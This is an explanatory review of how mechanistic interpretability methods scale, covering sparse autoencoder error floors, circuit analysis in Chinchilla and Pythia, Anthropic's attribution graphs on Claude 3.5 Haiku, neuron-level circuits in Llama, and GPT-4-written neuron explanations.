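Curvature and intrinsic dimension rise and fall together in Gemma, so the same team built 150 artificial surfaces on which they could vary the two separately. They started with flat sheets of 4 to 16 dimensions in a 128-dimensional space and added ripples of a chosen height to all but 13. They then trained autoencoders on each surface, using 256 to 4,096 latents, of which 32 were active at a time.

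Intrinsic dimension alone accounted for 82% of the variation in how quickly error fell with dictionary size, and curvature for 9%. Curvature accounted for 51% of the variation in the error that remained at 4,096 latents, and intrinsic dimension for 23%. The autoencoders reconstructed the flat surfaces almost perfectly, as expected, because 32 latents are more than enough for a flat surface of at most 16 dimensions.

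These results leave out surfaces with six dimensions or fewer, because 32 active latents are enough to capture their curvature. To a first approximation, a surface of d dimensions can bend into at most d(d + 1)/2 further directions. A six-dimensional surface therefore spans at most 6 + 21 = 27 directions, which 32 latents can cover, while a seven-dimensional one can span 7 + 28 = 35, which is too many.

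The Gemma layers with estimated error floors have intrinsic dimensions of roughly 15 to 26. By the same formula, covering every direction would take 135 to 377 active latents, but the comparisons use only 50. This might help explain why OpenAI found that raising the number of active latents lowered the error far more than enlarging the dictionary did.

In an appendix, Zaher and colleagues argue that when few latents are active, the error from curvature would remain even in an infinitely large dictionary. That seems too strong, given Gao and colleagues' point that an infinitely large dictionary could have an entry for every activation. In their conclusion, Zaher and colleagues more cautiously write that larger dictionaries reduce the error only slowly over the sizes people can train, and they leave open whether the error would persist as dictionaries grow without limit.

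Some of the apparent floor could also come from undertraining. Google trained dictionaries of up to 16,000 latents on 4 billion tokens and those with a million latents on 16 billion, but by OpenAI's rule for how training should grow with dictionary size, the largest needed about 60 billion. Zaher and colleagues avoided this problem in their synthetic surfaces by using one training rule for all of them, but that doesn't rule it out in Gemma. The same doubt applies to the flat nonlinear error that Engels and colleagues found, because it comes from the same collection of autoencoders.

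Neither study shows that the error gets worse in larger models. Layers from the 2B and 9B models followed roughly the same relationship between activation geometry and exponent. This suggests that a larger model would be harder to reconstruct if its activations were more curved or had more dimensions, but two model sizes are too few to tell whether that happens.

### Many latents for one feature

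A curved feature, such as a circle, could also cause problems by using up latents. *Understanding sparse autoencoder scaling in the presence of feature manifolds* gives a mathematical account of when this would happen, assuming that training assigns each latent to the feature where it reduces the average loss most.

Suppose the i-th most common feature appears with probability proportional to i^(−(1+α)), and the loss on a feature with m latents falls as m^(−β). The number of features found then grows in proportion to the dictionary size N if β is larger than α, but only as N^((1+β)/(1+α)) if β is smaller, because common features keep gaining latents.

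In one simulation, a single curved feature absorbed so many latents that a dictionary of 100 million found only 3 million features.

Nobody knows the real values of α and β. Michaud and colleagues speculate that α is between 0.07 and 0.34, based on how the loss of language models falls with their size. For artificial features shaped like hollow spheres of six to eight dimensions, they measured β at roughly 0.05, which is below that range. The effect on the number of features found could still be modest, since with α = 0.34 and β = 0.05 the formula gives about six times as many features for ten times as many latents.

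Hollow spheres may be the wrong model, though, because a feature on a hollow sphere always has the same strength, whereas real features often vary in strength between inputs. When Michaud and colleagues let the strength vary, the autoencoders stopped adding useful latents after about two per dimension. The autoencoders learned a set of basic directions and combined them, instead of covering the surface with ever narrower latents. The researchers consider this probably the strongest argument that curved features do not cause the problem in practice.

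Their check of Gemma Scope suggests the same. If many latents covered one curved feature, their directions should be nearly identical. In dictionaries for the middle of Gemma 2 2B, few latents had such a close neighbour. Some dictionaries had between 10 and 100 latents whose cosine similarity with a neighbour was above 0.97 (1 means the same direction), but in the one they examined closely, the neighbours were all dead. A dictionary for an image model had a meaningful fraction of near-identical latents, but these might be duplicates.

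However, a sparse autoencoder that learns basic directions for a six-dimensional feature could need up to six active latents every time the feature appears, which leaves fewer for everything else when k is fixed. Curved features may therefore raise the error without wasting much of the dictionary.

### Whether the errors are unusually harmful

Researchers also dispute how much damage the remaining error does. A 2024 experiment on GPT-2 small compared replacing an activation with the autoencoder's reconstruction to moving it the same distance in a random direction. The reconstruction changed the model's predictions much more. If that comparison is fair, autoencoders miss what most affects the model's predictions, and unexplained variance understates the damage.

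The comparison depends on how the random direction is chosen. Real activations vary a lot in some directions and very little in others. If every direction is equally likely, the one chosen will mostly point where activations hardly vary. In *Activation plateaus & sensitive directions in GPT2*, Heimersheim and Mendel (2024) found that changes in such directions affect GPT-2 much less than random changes with the same pattern of variation as real activations.

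Their own random changes had a flaw, which Lee and Heimersheim (2024) identified in *Investigating Sensitive Directions in GPT-2*. Each change moved the original activation towards a randomly generated one. This also removed part of the original, which has a large effect by itself. Lee and Heimersheim instead used the difference between two randomly generated activations. They reproduced the original gap with the old comparison, but with the new one the average effect was generally close to the reconstruction's. The two were nearly the same at layer 6, though other layers varied considerably. Heimersheim later added a note to the earlier report saying he was less confident in its results on sensitive directions.

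Autoencoder errors seem to be about as harmful as realistic random errors of the same size. That removes the reason to think they are uniquely harmful, but realistic random errors still do a lot of damage. The experiments used only one small model, so they can't show whether the errors are more harmful in larger models.

The size of the reconstruction error alone doesn't determine how much it changes the model's predictions, either. Lee and Heimersheim also tested autoencoders trained to preserve the model's output, alone or together with its activations. These can have large reconstruction errors and still change the predictions very little.

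In Gemma 2 2B, the remaining error seems to matter for at least one task. *What is the functional role of SAE errors?* reports that, in a circuit for subject-verb agreement, removing the error from the residual stream completely destroyed performance. This result alone doesn't show that the error contained information about grammar, because removing it may have pushed the activations outside the range that later layers can process.

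### Lowering the error with a better autoencoder

If a new design lowered the error with the same number of active latents, some of the error must have come from the old design. Zaher and colleagues suggest dictionaries whose directions change with position on the surface, which would fit curves better than fixed directions can. They leave building these dictionaries to future work.

In *Toward Identifiable Sparse Autoencoders*, Nelson, Karaletsos and Locatello (2026) kept the straight directions but changed other parts of the autoencoder. They allowed negative coefficients, so one latent can represent both a direction and its opposite. They added a training term that encourages latents that are active together to have distinct directions. They also replaced the usual single-step encoder with one that revises its choice of latents five times.

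Their test on artificial data shows how much error the autoencoder alone can cause. They built each vector from a few of 4,096 known directions, with no noise or curvature, and trained dictionaries with exactly 4,096 latents. An ordinary TopK autoencoder had an error of 0.447 on inputs of length 1. Allowing negative coefficients lowered the error to 0.318, and the five-step encoder lowered it to 0.001. All of the data had sparse structure, but someone who saw only the ordinary autoencoder's results could easily have concluded that much of it did not.

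The gains on real activations were much smaller. For Pythia-160M, a small language model, the version with all three changes lowered the error from 0.166 to 0.148, or about 11%, with the same dictionary size and k = 40. For an image model, the reduction was about 12%. So the ordinary encoder causes some of the error, but most of the error remained after the change that nearly eliminated it on artificial data. Real activations may have structure that a few linear directions can't capture, or the new autoencoder may be harder to train on them.

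It is also unclear whether the design would work at the sizes in Gemma Scope. As the equation is written, the five-step encoder adds a matrix with a row and a column for every latent. Unless it can be stored more compactly, this matrix would contain about 17 million numbers for 4,096 latents and a trillion for a million latents.

### Whether retraining gives the same dictionary

Low error doesn't guarantee that an autoencoder has found the model's own features. If it had, retraining it from a different random starting point should give roughly the same dictionary and the same active latents for each input.

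Nelson and colleagues tested this by training several autoencoders on the same activations and matching their latents. For ordinary TopK autoencoders on Pythia-160M, the dictionaries were fairly similar, with an average cosine similarity of 0.81 between matched latents. The active latents agreed much less. The number of shared latents divided by the number active in either autoencoder averaged 0.40, which corresponds to about 23 shared latents when each autoencoder has 40 active. They also proved that two autoencoders with identical dictionaries can use different latents for the same input and reconstruct it equally well.

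The version with the lowest reconstruction error on Pythia-160M gave the least stable results, with an overlap of only 0.38. Allowing negative coefficients without the other two changes raised the overlap to 0.63 but made the error slightly worse than the ordinary autoencoder's.

Some of this instability may come from stopping training too early. *Timescale Separation in Sparse Dictionary Learning* reports that, on a very small transformer, reconstruction error levelled off within 20 passes through the training data, but dictionaries from different runs kept becoming more similar for more than 1,000 passes, reaching a similarity of 0.73. Given enough training, dictionaries of different sizes on Pythia-410M all ended up 4.3 to 4.7 times as similar as random ones.

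*Reconstruction Converges Before Decoder Reproducibility in Sparse Autoencoders* describes the same problem when compute is limited. The error can appear to have converged while dictionaries from different runs are barely more alike than expected by chance. More training may therefore produce a dictionary that other researchers can reproduce, even when it no longer improves the reconstruction.

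## Circuit analysis from small models to Claude

A dictionary of latents lists what a model represents at one layer, but not how the model gets from a prompt to an answer. Circuit analysis traces those steps. Researchers found most early language model circuits in GPT-2 small or smaller models, so it was unclear whether the methods would work on a model hundreds of times larger.

### Multiple choice in Chinchilla

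*Does Circuit Analysis Interpretability Scale?* (Lieberum, Rahtz and colleagues, 2023) applied circuit analysis to Chinchilla, a Google DeepMind model with 70 billion parameters. The test material was MMLU, a benchmark of multiple-choice exam questions, where the model has to output the letter of the correct answer. Chinchilla models with 1 billion and 7 billion parameters chose the right letter 25% and 26% of the time, about as often as guessing, while the 70-billion-parameter model did so 68% of the time. The paper examines only how the model gets from the correct answer to its letter, not how it arrives at the answer.

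Chinchilla has 80 layers, each with one MLP and 64 attention heads. Each head copies information from certain earlier tokens. The model's final scores for A, B, C and D are the sum of these components' contributions, up to a scaling factor, so the researchers could calculate how much each component directly favoured the correct letter. They found that 45 components (32 of the 5,120 heads and 13 of the 80 MLPs) supplied 80% of the total positive contribution.

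They then ran the model on one question, but replaced the outputs of these 45 components with their outputs from a second question that had a different answer. The model mostly switched to the second question's letter, recovering most of its normal accuracy. But the copied outputs already contain whatever the earlier layers computed, so this experiment identifies only the last part of the circuit.

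Working out what the components do was harder. The "correct letter" heads were the most interesting. They attend to the label of the correct answer and copy it to the output. A head determines which tokens to attend to by comparing a query vector from the current token with a key vector from each earlier token. Lieberum and colleagues compressed these queries and keys to three dimensions without hurting the heads' performance. They guessed that the three dimensions encode an item's place in a list, such as "second item".

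They tested this guess on altered prompts. Changing the punctuation between the options or removing the introductory sentence made little difference. When they replaced A, B, C and D with random capital letters, however, the compressed version recovered only a third to half of the loss. The three dimensions therefore seem to encode partly an item's place in the list and partly something specific to the letters A to D. (They also tried the numbers 1 to 4, but Chinchilla itself did badly on those prompts.)

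The tools for finding important components worked at 70 billion parameters, but the description of what those components compute was only partly right. It is hard to tell whether size caused the difficulty, because the smaller Chinchilla models can't do the task and so there is no small-model explanation to compare with. Lieberum and colleagues also note that earlier work on small models usually paid less attention to what information flows through a circuit. The descriptions from that work might fail on altered inputs too.

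### The same task at different sizes

Researchers can compare small and large models more directly on simple tasks that both can do. In *LLM Circuit Analyses Are Consistent Across Training and Scale*, Tigges, Hanna and colleagues (2024) traced circuits for four such tasks in Pythia models with 70 million to 2.8 billion parameters, at many points during training. For each task, they searched for the smallest set of connections that kept at least 80% of the model's performance.

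They looked most closely at sentences that mention John and Mary together and then end with "John gave a drink to", which the model should complete with "Mary". In models with at least 160 million parameters, some attention heads detected the repeated name, others used this to direct attention away from it, and a last group copied the remaining name. The 160-million-parameter model lacked one type of head that the larger models used to detect repetition, but its broad algorithm was the same. The algorithm also stayed the same during training, even though individual heads sometimes lost their roles to others.

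This is encouraging, because an explanation found in a small model can at least serve as a first guess about a larger one. Circuits had more components in larger models, with correlations between model size and circuit size of 0.6 to 0.9 depending on the task, but these correlations don't measure how fast circuits grow. Tigges and colleagues also warn that harder tasks may allow more varied algorithms, so the similarity might not hold for them.

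Later measurements of circuit size seem contradictory unless we distinguish the share of a model's connections that are in the circuit from the number. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (2026) found that this share fell from 30.9% to 2.8% as Pythia models grew. But the number of possible connections grows roughly with the square of the number of components. A model with seven times as many components has about 49 times as many possible connections, so even if the share were eleven times smaller, there would be more than four times as many connections to understand.

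Circuit accuracy in that experiment peaked at 96.4% for the 410-million-parameter model, then fell to 93.1% at 1 billion parameters and 87.9% at 1.4 billion. Circuits may become harder to isolate in larger models, or the procedure may simply have cut away too much.

For one very simple mechanism, the count barely grows at all. Induction heads continue a repeated pattern, so that after "Aunt Sally" earlier in a text, a second "Aunt" leads to "Sally". *Spectral Probe-Circuits* (2026) reports these circuit sizes:

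| Model | Heads in induction circuit | Total heads |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 (124 million) | 3 to 6 | 144 |
| Pythia 410M | 11 | 384 |
| Pythia 1B | 3 | 128 |
| OLMo 1B | 3 | 256 |
| OLMoE (1 billion active, 7 billion total) | 4 | 256 |

Pythia 1B has only a third as many heads as Pythia 410M, so parameter count is only a rough guide to how many components researchers must search. Induction is also about the easiest case to study, since even a two-layer model can do it. People mostly want to understand how large models do things that small ones can't, and for those tasks researchers need a method that works without already knowing roughly what the circuit looks like.

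### How an attribution graph works

In March 2025, Anthropic published a method of this kind. It produces an attribution graph, a diagram of the steps that lead to one output token on one prompt. *Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues, 2025) describes the method and tests it mainly on a small 18-layer research model. *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025) applies it to Claude 3.5 Haiku, then Anthropic's lightweight production model.

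The researchers start by training a cross-layer transcoder. A transcoder resembles a sparse autoencoder, but it predicts an MLP's output from the MLP's input, so it imitates a computation instead of reconstructing an activation. In the cross-layer version, each latent reads the residual stream at one layer and can contribute to the predicted MLP outputs at that layer and every later one:

Encoder: a^ℓ = JumpReLU(W_enc^ℓ x^ℓ)

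Decoder: ŷ^ℓ = W_dec^(1→ℓ) a^1 + W_dec^(2→ℓ) a^2 + … + W_dec^(ℓ→ℓ) a^ℓ

Here x^ℓ is the residual stream at layer ℓ, a^ℓ holds the strengths of that layer's latents, and ŷ^ℓ is the predicted MLP output. JumpReLU sets any value below a threshold to zero. Training minimises the squared prediction error summed over all layers, plus a penalty on active latents.

Letting latents write to many layers makes the graphs shorter. On the prompt "Zagreb:Croatia::Copenhagen:", ordinary transcoders, which are trained separately for each layer, gave a seven-step chain of Copenhagen latents, each activating the next. The cross-layer transcoder reduced this chain to latents in the first layer.

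The replacement model uses the transcoder's predictions in place of every MLP's output and keeps the original attention layers. Its errors build up from layer to layer, so the researchers instead trace circuits on a local version built for each prompt. This version adds error nodes containing the exact difference between the real and predicted MLP outputs, and it fixes the attention patterns and normalisation factors at their values in the original model. These changes guarantee that its output exactly matches the original's, so the match doesn't show that the two models work the same way inside.

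With those parts fixed, the effect of one latent on the input to another is linear. The edge from a source s to a target t has weight a_s × w, where a_s is the source's strength and w is the combined weight of the direct routes between them. A latent's total input is the sum of its incoming edge weights. Error nodes have outgoing edges but no incoming ones, so nobody can trace the computation back past them.

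The raw graph can have millions of edges even for a short prompt, so the researchers prune it. They take the absolute values of the edge weights, rescale them so that the inputs to each node add up to 1, and put them in a matrix A. The influence of one node on another is then the sum over all paths between them:

B = A + A² + A³ + … = (I − A)⁻¹ − I

For example, a path with two edges of 0.5 and 0.4 contributes 0.2. The researchers keep the nodes that together account for about 80% of the influence on the output. This typically leaves about one in ten nodes and one in 500 edges. Finally, a person labels the remaining latents and groups similar ones together.

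Longer prompts are much harder to analyze. The largest transcoder for Haiku has an average of 235 active latents per token, so a 10-token prompt has about 2,350 and a 1,000-token prompt about 235,000. The number of pairs that might be connected grows with the square of the prompt's length, from nearly 3 million to nearly 28 billion. These are upper limits, because many pairs are in the wrong order to be connected. Pruning makes the graph easier for a person to read. A version of the method for longer prompts avoids computing most of the graph, but it relies on guesses about which nodes matter as it runs.

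### Dallas, Texas, Austin

Haiku completes "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is" with "Austin". It could do this in two steps, by working out that Dallas is in Texas and then recalling the capital of Texas, or it could have memorised a link between Dallas and Austin.

The attribution graph contains both routes. In the two-step route, Dallas latents activate Texas latents, and latents for the word "capital" activate a group that Lindsey and colleagues call "say a capital". The Texas and "say a capital" latents both promote a "say Austin" group. The other route is a shortcut from Dallas to Austin that skips Texas.

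The researchers checked the graph by setting each group of latents in Haiku itself to a negative multiple of its normal strength. Suppressing the Dallas group weakened the Texas group but hardly affected the "say a capital" group, and the model output other state capitals instead. Suppressing the "capital" group weakened "say a capital" and left Texas largely unchanged. When they suppressed Texas and activated California latents from a similar prompt about Oakland, Haiku output "Sacramento".

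Some of these results are stronger evidence than others. Ameisen and colleagues point out that the method nearly guarantees the direct effects. If the graph has an edge from Dallas to Texas, and the attention patterns are fixed, suppressing the Dallas latents must reduce the input to the Texas latents. The method doesn't guarantee the later effects or the final answer in this way, so those are real tests, and the switch to Sacramento is the most convincing result. The need for such strong interventions suggests that the latents capture only part of the mechanism.

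*Cross-Layer Transcoders are incentivized to learn Unfaithful Circuits*, presented at ICML 2026, tests these transcoders on an artificial model whose true circuit is known. The transcoders could replace a multi-step computation with a sum of one-step computations that gave the same output, and common sparsity penalties encouraged this. The paper also gives preliminary evidence from real language models, where cross-layer and single-layer transcoders sometimes implied very different circuits for the same behaviour.

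A bias like this would tend to hide steps, so it probably doesn't cast doubt on the Texas step, which interventions also support. The direct route from Dallas to Austin is less certain, because a transcoder that skips steps could produce a shortcut that the model doesn't have.

### How closely the replacement model matches

The strictest test is to run the replacement model without error nodes and check whether it predicts the same next token as the original. With the largest transcoder (10 million latents) for the 18-layer research model, the predictions matched 50% of the time. The test used only tokens that the original model predicted correctly with less than 80% confidence, so the match rate would probably be higher on ordinary text. The rate rose with the number of latents and was higher for cross-layer transcoders than for single-layer ones. The 50% figure comes from the research model,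 although it is often attributed to Claude.

For Haiku, Ameisen and colleagues report reconstruction error instead:

| | 18-layer model | Claude 3.5 Haiku |
|---|---|---|
| Latents in largest transcoder | 10 million | 30 million |
| Training tokens | about 3 billion | about 16 billion |
| Active latents per token | 88 | 235 |
| Unexplained variance | 11.5% | 21.7% |

Haiku's transcoder had three times as many latents as the 18-layer model's and used more of them per token, but it left nearly twice as much unexplained. This fits the finding on the GPT-4 family that larger models need larger dictionaries. But the comparison covers only two models, and they differ in more than size, since only Haiku had been fine-tuned as an assistant.

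A more capable model may have some mechanisms that are easier to recognise, even if its activations as a whole are harder to reconstruct. Haiku and the 18-layer model both add two-digit numbers by working out the last digit and the approximate size of the answer along separate paths. Ameisen and colleagues presented Haiku's version because its patterns were clearer. The 18-layer model's latents were less precise, which they suggest may be why it is slightly worse at addition. Haiku also used the same latents across languages more often than a smaller model did.

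Two other scores measure how much of a graph consists of latents instead of errors. The completeness score is the average share of each node's incoming influence that doesn't come from error nodes, with more weight on nodes that matter more for the output. The replacement score, which is stricter, is the share of influence from the prompt to the output that travels along paths with no error nodes. One error node near the output can therefore greatly lower the replacement score while hardly affecting completeness. In one example from the 18-layer model, the cross-layer transcoder scored 0.80 for completeness and 0.61 for replacement. Single-layer transcoders had nearly the same completeness, 0.78, but a replacement score of only 0.37.

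On 260 prompts, Ameisen and colleagues found "large but diminishing returns from scaling the number of features" on these two scores. The number of features is a measure of the interpretability tool's size, and diminishing returns are normal as such a tool grows.

Larger transcoders may also imitate the model's mechanisms slightly worse, which is less expected. They therefore don't necessarily give a more faithful account of how the model would respond to a change. The researchers made the same change to the local replacement model and the original, then compared the effects. One layer later, the effects pointed in similar directions, with a cosine similarity of about 0.8, but they diverged over further layers. With the largest transcoders, the directions of the effects showed signs of matching slightly less well, and the sizes of the effects matched clearly worse.

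Larger dictionaries can also split one concept into narrower ones. Lindsey's group found no single latent that was active on all twelve prompts they examined that Haiku completes with "during", and latents became less general as the transcoder grew. People group related latents by hand to deal with this, so extra latents can add work as well as detail.

### A quarter of prompts

The best-known figure from this research is that the graphs gave "satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts we've tried". People sometimes cite it as a measure of how much of a large model researchers can understand, or as a sign that the method is reaching its limits.

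The estimate doesn't support either reading. Lindsey and colleagues call it rough and say the rate is difficult to quantify. It depends on what they found satisfying and on prompts they picked themselves, many presumably because they looked interesting or tractable. It also comes from a single model. A scaling result would need the same prompts and the same standard of success on models of several sizes, and ideally judges who didn't know which model they were looking at.

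The researchers say that even when a graph gives a satisfying account of a prompt, it captures only a small fraction of the model's mechanisms.

The failures are more informative than the rate because some have a clear cause. Many come from fixing the attention patterns, so a graph can show what information moved between tokens but not why. When Haiku answers a multiple-choice question about the year World War II ended, the graph traces its answer "B" back to the "B" in the prompt but doesn't explain how the model picked that option. Lieberum and colleagues had partly explained this step in Chinchilla by studying queries and keys. The newer method works on many more kinds of prompt, but it can miss something that an older one found.

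Other failures come from reconstruction error. When a request for malware was written in scrambled capital letters, almost all the nodes on the scrambled words were error nodes, so the researchers could see latents related to refusal but couldn't trace where they came from. A larger or better-trained dictionary might help, but it wouldn't fix the problem with attention.

When a graph does work, Lindsey and colleagues say, a trained person can often spot the key mechanisms within ten minutes and get the overall picture in one or two hours, although follow-up experiments take longer.

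### Attribution graphs on other models

Other groups soon took up the method. Neuronpedia, an online platform for interpretability research, describes replications and extensions by researchers from Anthropic, Decode, EleutherAI, Goodfire and Google DeepMind. By 2026, researchers had published several coverage figures, mostly for fairly small models.

*CLT-Forge* (2026) introduces a software library for training cross-layer transcoders and reports replacement scores of about 0.8 and completeness scores of about 0.95 on both GPT-2 and Llama-3.2-1B. *Cross-Layer TopK* (2026) reports that a new design with 360 active latents per token averaged 0.62 for replacement and 0.90 for completeness over 100 prompts. A related design with 289 active latents per token averaged 0.58 for replacement and 0.89 for completeness.

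These scores can't be reliably compared to find a trend with model size, because the groups used different prompts, dictionaries and numbers of active latents, all of which affect the results. The replacement score can also miss problems. *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders* (2026), which covers models up to Gemma 3 27B, treats it as a measure of reconstruction. The paper tests whether the replacement model can stand in for the original as a whole by comparing their output probabilities and most likely tokens. It also uses attribution graphs on a 26-billion-parameter version of Gemma 4, so the method runs on open models much larger than Llama-3.2-1B.

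Ameisen and colleagues estimate that training a cross-layer transcoder with 2 million latents for Gemma 2 2B would take about 210 hours on an H100, a graphics processor widely used for AI. Training one with 5 million latents for the 9B model would take about 3,800 hours, which is about eighteen times the compute for a model around four times larger. But they chose these dictionary sizes as examples, and the two transcoders wouldn't necessarily be equally good, so we can't infer from these estimates how fast the compute needed for a given level of understanding grows.

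### Circuits made of neurons

If the dictionary is the main obstacle, one solution is to do without it. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (Arora, Wu and colleagues, 2026) traces circuits directly on the MLP neurons of Llama 3.1 8B. Most of the team works at Transluce, a research organisation that builds tools for understanding AI systems.

They tested the circuits on subject-verb agreement, such as choosing "are" and not "is" after "The parents". To score a circuit C, they set everything outside it to its average value and measured m, the gap between the model's scores for the right and wrong verb:

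Faithfulness = (m(C) − m(∅)) / (m(M) − m(∅))

M is the whole model, and ∅ is the model with every node set to its average. A score of 1 means that the circuit alone reproduces the full gap between the two. A reverse test set the circuit's nodes to their averages and kept the rest, which should destroy the behaviour if the circuit contains everything relevant.

About 200 of the model's roughly 460,000 neurons were enough for nearly perfect scores on both tests. With sparse autoencoders, about the same number of latents was needed. Earlier comparisons had made neurons look much worse, and the paper gives two reasons. They used the MLP's output, where the contributions of many neurons are already mixed together, and this alone made circuits about 100 times larger. They also used a less accurate method for estimating which neurons matter.

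The new estimate uses a simplified copy of the model, with the nonlinear operations fixed at their values for the current input. But this copy needs no training, it gives the same output as the original, and the final tests run on the original model. There are no error nodes, so the floor on reconstruction error doesn't apply.

Arora and colleagues also repeated the Dallas example on the chat version of Llama. Their method picked out 257 neurons, and they chose 23 of these by hand, using automatically written descriptions. The 23 neurons fell into the same six groups that Anthropic had found in Haiku. For five of the six groups, changing the group's strength changed the model's top answer as expected. In most of 50 similar questions, adjusting a single neuron made the model name the state instead of its capital.

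This seems to conflict with Anthropic's finding that transcoders clearly beat neurons on every measure it tried, but the two groups selected neurons differently. Anthropic kept the neurons with the strongest activations, while Transluce kept those with the most influence on the output. A weakly active neuron can strongly affect the output, so Anthropic's comparison may have underrated neurons. However, a small circuit of neurons can still be hard to understand, because the individual neurons may be hard to interpret.

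The agreement task is also much simpler than most of what large models do, and the main results come from a single model. Extra experiments on Gemma 2 2B and 9B support the same conclusion about neurons and autoencoders, but they do not test how circuits grow with model size.

Even on this task, connections were harder to reduce than neurons. When the researchers started from the 1,000 most important neurons and removed connections between them, they needed about 100,000 connections to keep faithfulness above 80%. They say a reasonably complete circuit has too many neurons for a person to interpret easily, and they have since built an automated system to group and describe the neurons.

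## Early tests of single neurons in larger models

A circuit made of neurons is useful only if someone can work out what each neuron does. Two studies from 2023 tested how well this can be done in models of different sizes. One asked people to interpret neurons in image models, and the other used GPT-4 to interpret neurons in language models. Both helped spread the belief that larger models are no easier to interpret than smaller ones, or are harder.

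### Nine image models

Scale might make single units easier to interpret. A larger model has more units, so it might need less superposition, and each unit might then respond to fewer unrelated things. *Scale Alone Does not Improve Mechanistic Interpretability in Vision Models* (Zimmermann, Klein and Brendel, 2023) compared nine models, from GoogLeNet, which was nearly a decade old and has 6.8 million parameters, to ConvNeXt-B, which has 89 million. In two pairs, the models shared an architecture, but one was trained on about 1 million images and the other on 400 million.

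They picked 84 units at random from each model. For each unit, a participant saw nine images that activated it strongly, nine that activated it very weakly, and two new images, one of each kind. The participant had to pick the new image that activated the unit strongly, so guessing would be right 50% of the time. More than 1,900 people took part, and 76,000 of their roughly 133,000 responses passed the quality checks.

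People chose correctly about 80% of the time on all nine models, and most of the differences between models were not statistically significant. No model was easier to interpret than GoogLeNet, and two of the newest designs, ConvNeXt and the vision transformer ViT, scored lower. Training on 400 times as many images didn't raise the average score. It may have changed which layers people could interpret, because later layers scored higher than early ones in both models trained on the larger dataset.

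The researchers also replaced the example photographs with synthetic images, which a computer adjusts until they activate the unit as strongly as possible. Participants did worse with these on every model tested, and their scores tended to fall as the models' classification accuracy rose. This is the study's clearest sign that newer models are harder to interpret. But earlier researchers had developed the technique mainly on GoogLeNet. Zimmermann and colleagues retuned its most important settings for each model, but some of the decline could still come from other choices that suit GoogLeNet.

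The study is good evidence against a large benefit from scale in models of this kind, but weaker evidence against a small one, because the researchers chose the number of units so that the study could detect differences of about 10 percentage points. The largest model also had only 13 times as many parameters as the smallest, and all nine are tiny compared with current language models.

### What the image task measures

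A participant can do well on this task without knowing what the unit detects. Suppose a unit responds to feathers. The images that activate it most will mostly show birds, so someone who thinks it detects beaks will still pick the bird.

The task also covers only the extremes of a unit's behaviour. When Zimmermann and colleagues took the new images from around the 99th percentile of activations instead of the very top, accuracy dropped sharply on both models they retested. With synthetic examples, accuracy fell almost to chance. How easy people found a unit in the original task did not reliably predict how easy they found it in the harder one.

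Testing the whole range with people is expensive, though. *Beyond Top Activations* (2025) estimates that having three people label each of 50,000 images costs about $600 for one explanation of one neuron, and that a few thousand neurons could cost up to $1 million.

Another problem is that people can beat chance on the task without being shown strongly activating examples. In *Capability ≠ Interpretability*, Colin, Goetschalckx and colleagues (2026) repeated the task on two of the nine models, but replaced those examples with images from the middle of the unit's range. These images carry almost no information about what the unit detects, so people should have been guessing. They still beat chance, probably because they could rule out the image that resembled the weakly activating examples.

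| | ResNet-50 | ViT-B/32 |
|---|---|---|
| Original accuracy | 83% | 80% |
| Accuracy with uninformative examples | 60.0% | 53.6% |
| Difference | 23 points | 26 points |
| Difference as a share of the possible gain | 58% | 57% |

Colin and colleagues point out that subtracting the new baseline reverses the ranking of the two models. However, ResNet-50 had less room to improve because its baseline was already 60%. To adjust for this, the last row of the table divides the difference between each model's score and its baseline by the gap between that baseline and 100%. The two models then come out almost equal. So the control casts doubt on small differences between models, but it doesn't suggest that the original study missed a large one. The other seven models, including GoogLeNet, may have different baselines.

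Colin and colleagues then designed a task without this shortcut and used sparse autoencoder latents instead of individual units. Participants saw examples of what activated a latent, then clicked on the part of a new image where they expected the latent to be active. On a scale where 50 is chance and 100 is perfect, a standard vision transformer trained on labelled images scored 86. Four foundation models of similar size, which learn from large datasets without class labels and serve many tasks, scored between 71 and 80.

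The five models are about the same size, so that gap probably comes from how developers trained them. In the study's only comparison of sizes, a smaller version of the standard transformer scored 80, which slightly favours scale. Across all six models, the scores had no statistically significant relationship with classification accuracy, but six models are too few to rule one out. The best predictor was how concentrated a latent's activity was in one part of the image.

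*Mechanistic understanding and validation of large AI models with SemanticLens* (2025) reports that smaller and less accurate convolutional networks were usually less interpretable than larger ones, based on automated measures that its researchers had checked against human judgements. Vision transformers also tended to score low. Architecture and training seem to affect the interpretability of image models at least as much as size does, so it is hard to identify a size trend in a mixed set of models.

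### GPT-4 as the explainer

Language models have far too many neurons for people to examine each one. Bills, Cammarata and colleagues (2023), in *Language models can explain neurons in language models*, automated the work at OpenAI, using GPT-4 to study the neurons of GPT-2 XL, a model with 1.5 billion parameters. Their method has three steps:

1. Explain. GPT-4 reads text excerpts on which the neuron is most active, with the activation at each token converted to a whole number from 0 to 10, and writes a short explanation. *Rethinking SAE Evaluation* (2026) gives the usual input as five excerpts of 64 tokens.
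2. Simulate. GPT-4 receives only the explanation and some new text, and predicts the neuron's activation at each token. If the explanation is "days of the week", it should predict a high number for "Tuesday" and zero for "table".
3. Score. The score is the correlation between the predicted and real activations, where 1 is a perfect match and 0 means no linear relationship.

A correlation doesn't show whether the explanation captures what matters to the model, so the researchers also defined a score based on intervention:

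Ablation score = 1 − D(simulated) / D(mean)

D(simulated) is how much the model's output probabilities change, on average, when the predicted activations replace the neuron's real ones. D(mean) is the change when the neuron's average activation replaces them. The score is 1 if the predictions work as well as the real activations and 0 if they are no better than the average. Calculating this score takes much more compute, so Bills and colleagues mostly used correlation, which they found to be a reasonable substitute.

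Scores also depend on the text used. Most neurons are rarely active, so a random sample may contain almost no activity to predict. The researchers therefore also reported scores on a mixture of random excerpts and excerpts with strong activations.

GPT-4 wrote explanations for all 307,200 neurons, but only slightly more than 1,000, or about one in 300, scored 0.8 or higher. According to OpenAI's summary, most of these were not very interesting. In layer 10, the average score on the mixed excerpts was 0.147. For a neuron with that score, the simulation accounts for only about 2% of the variance in its activity on those excerpts.

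Scores fell in later layers and in larger subject models. Atkinson and Feucht (2024) write in their course notes, *Automated Interpretability*, that scores "plummet" as the subject model grows. OpenAI suggested this might be because later layers are harder to explain. Larger models usually have more layers, so the two trends may partly have the same cause.

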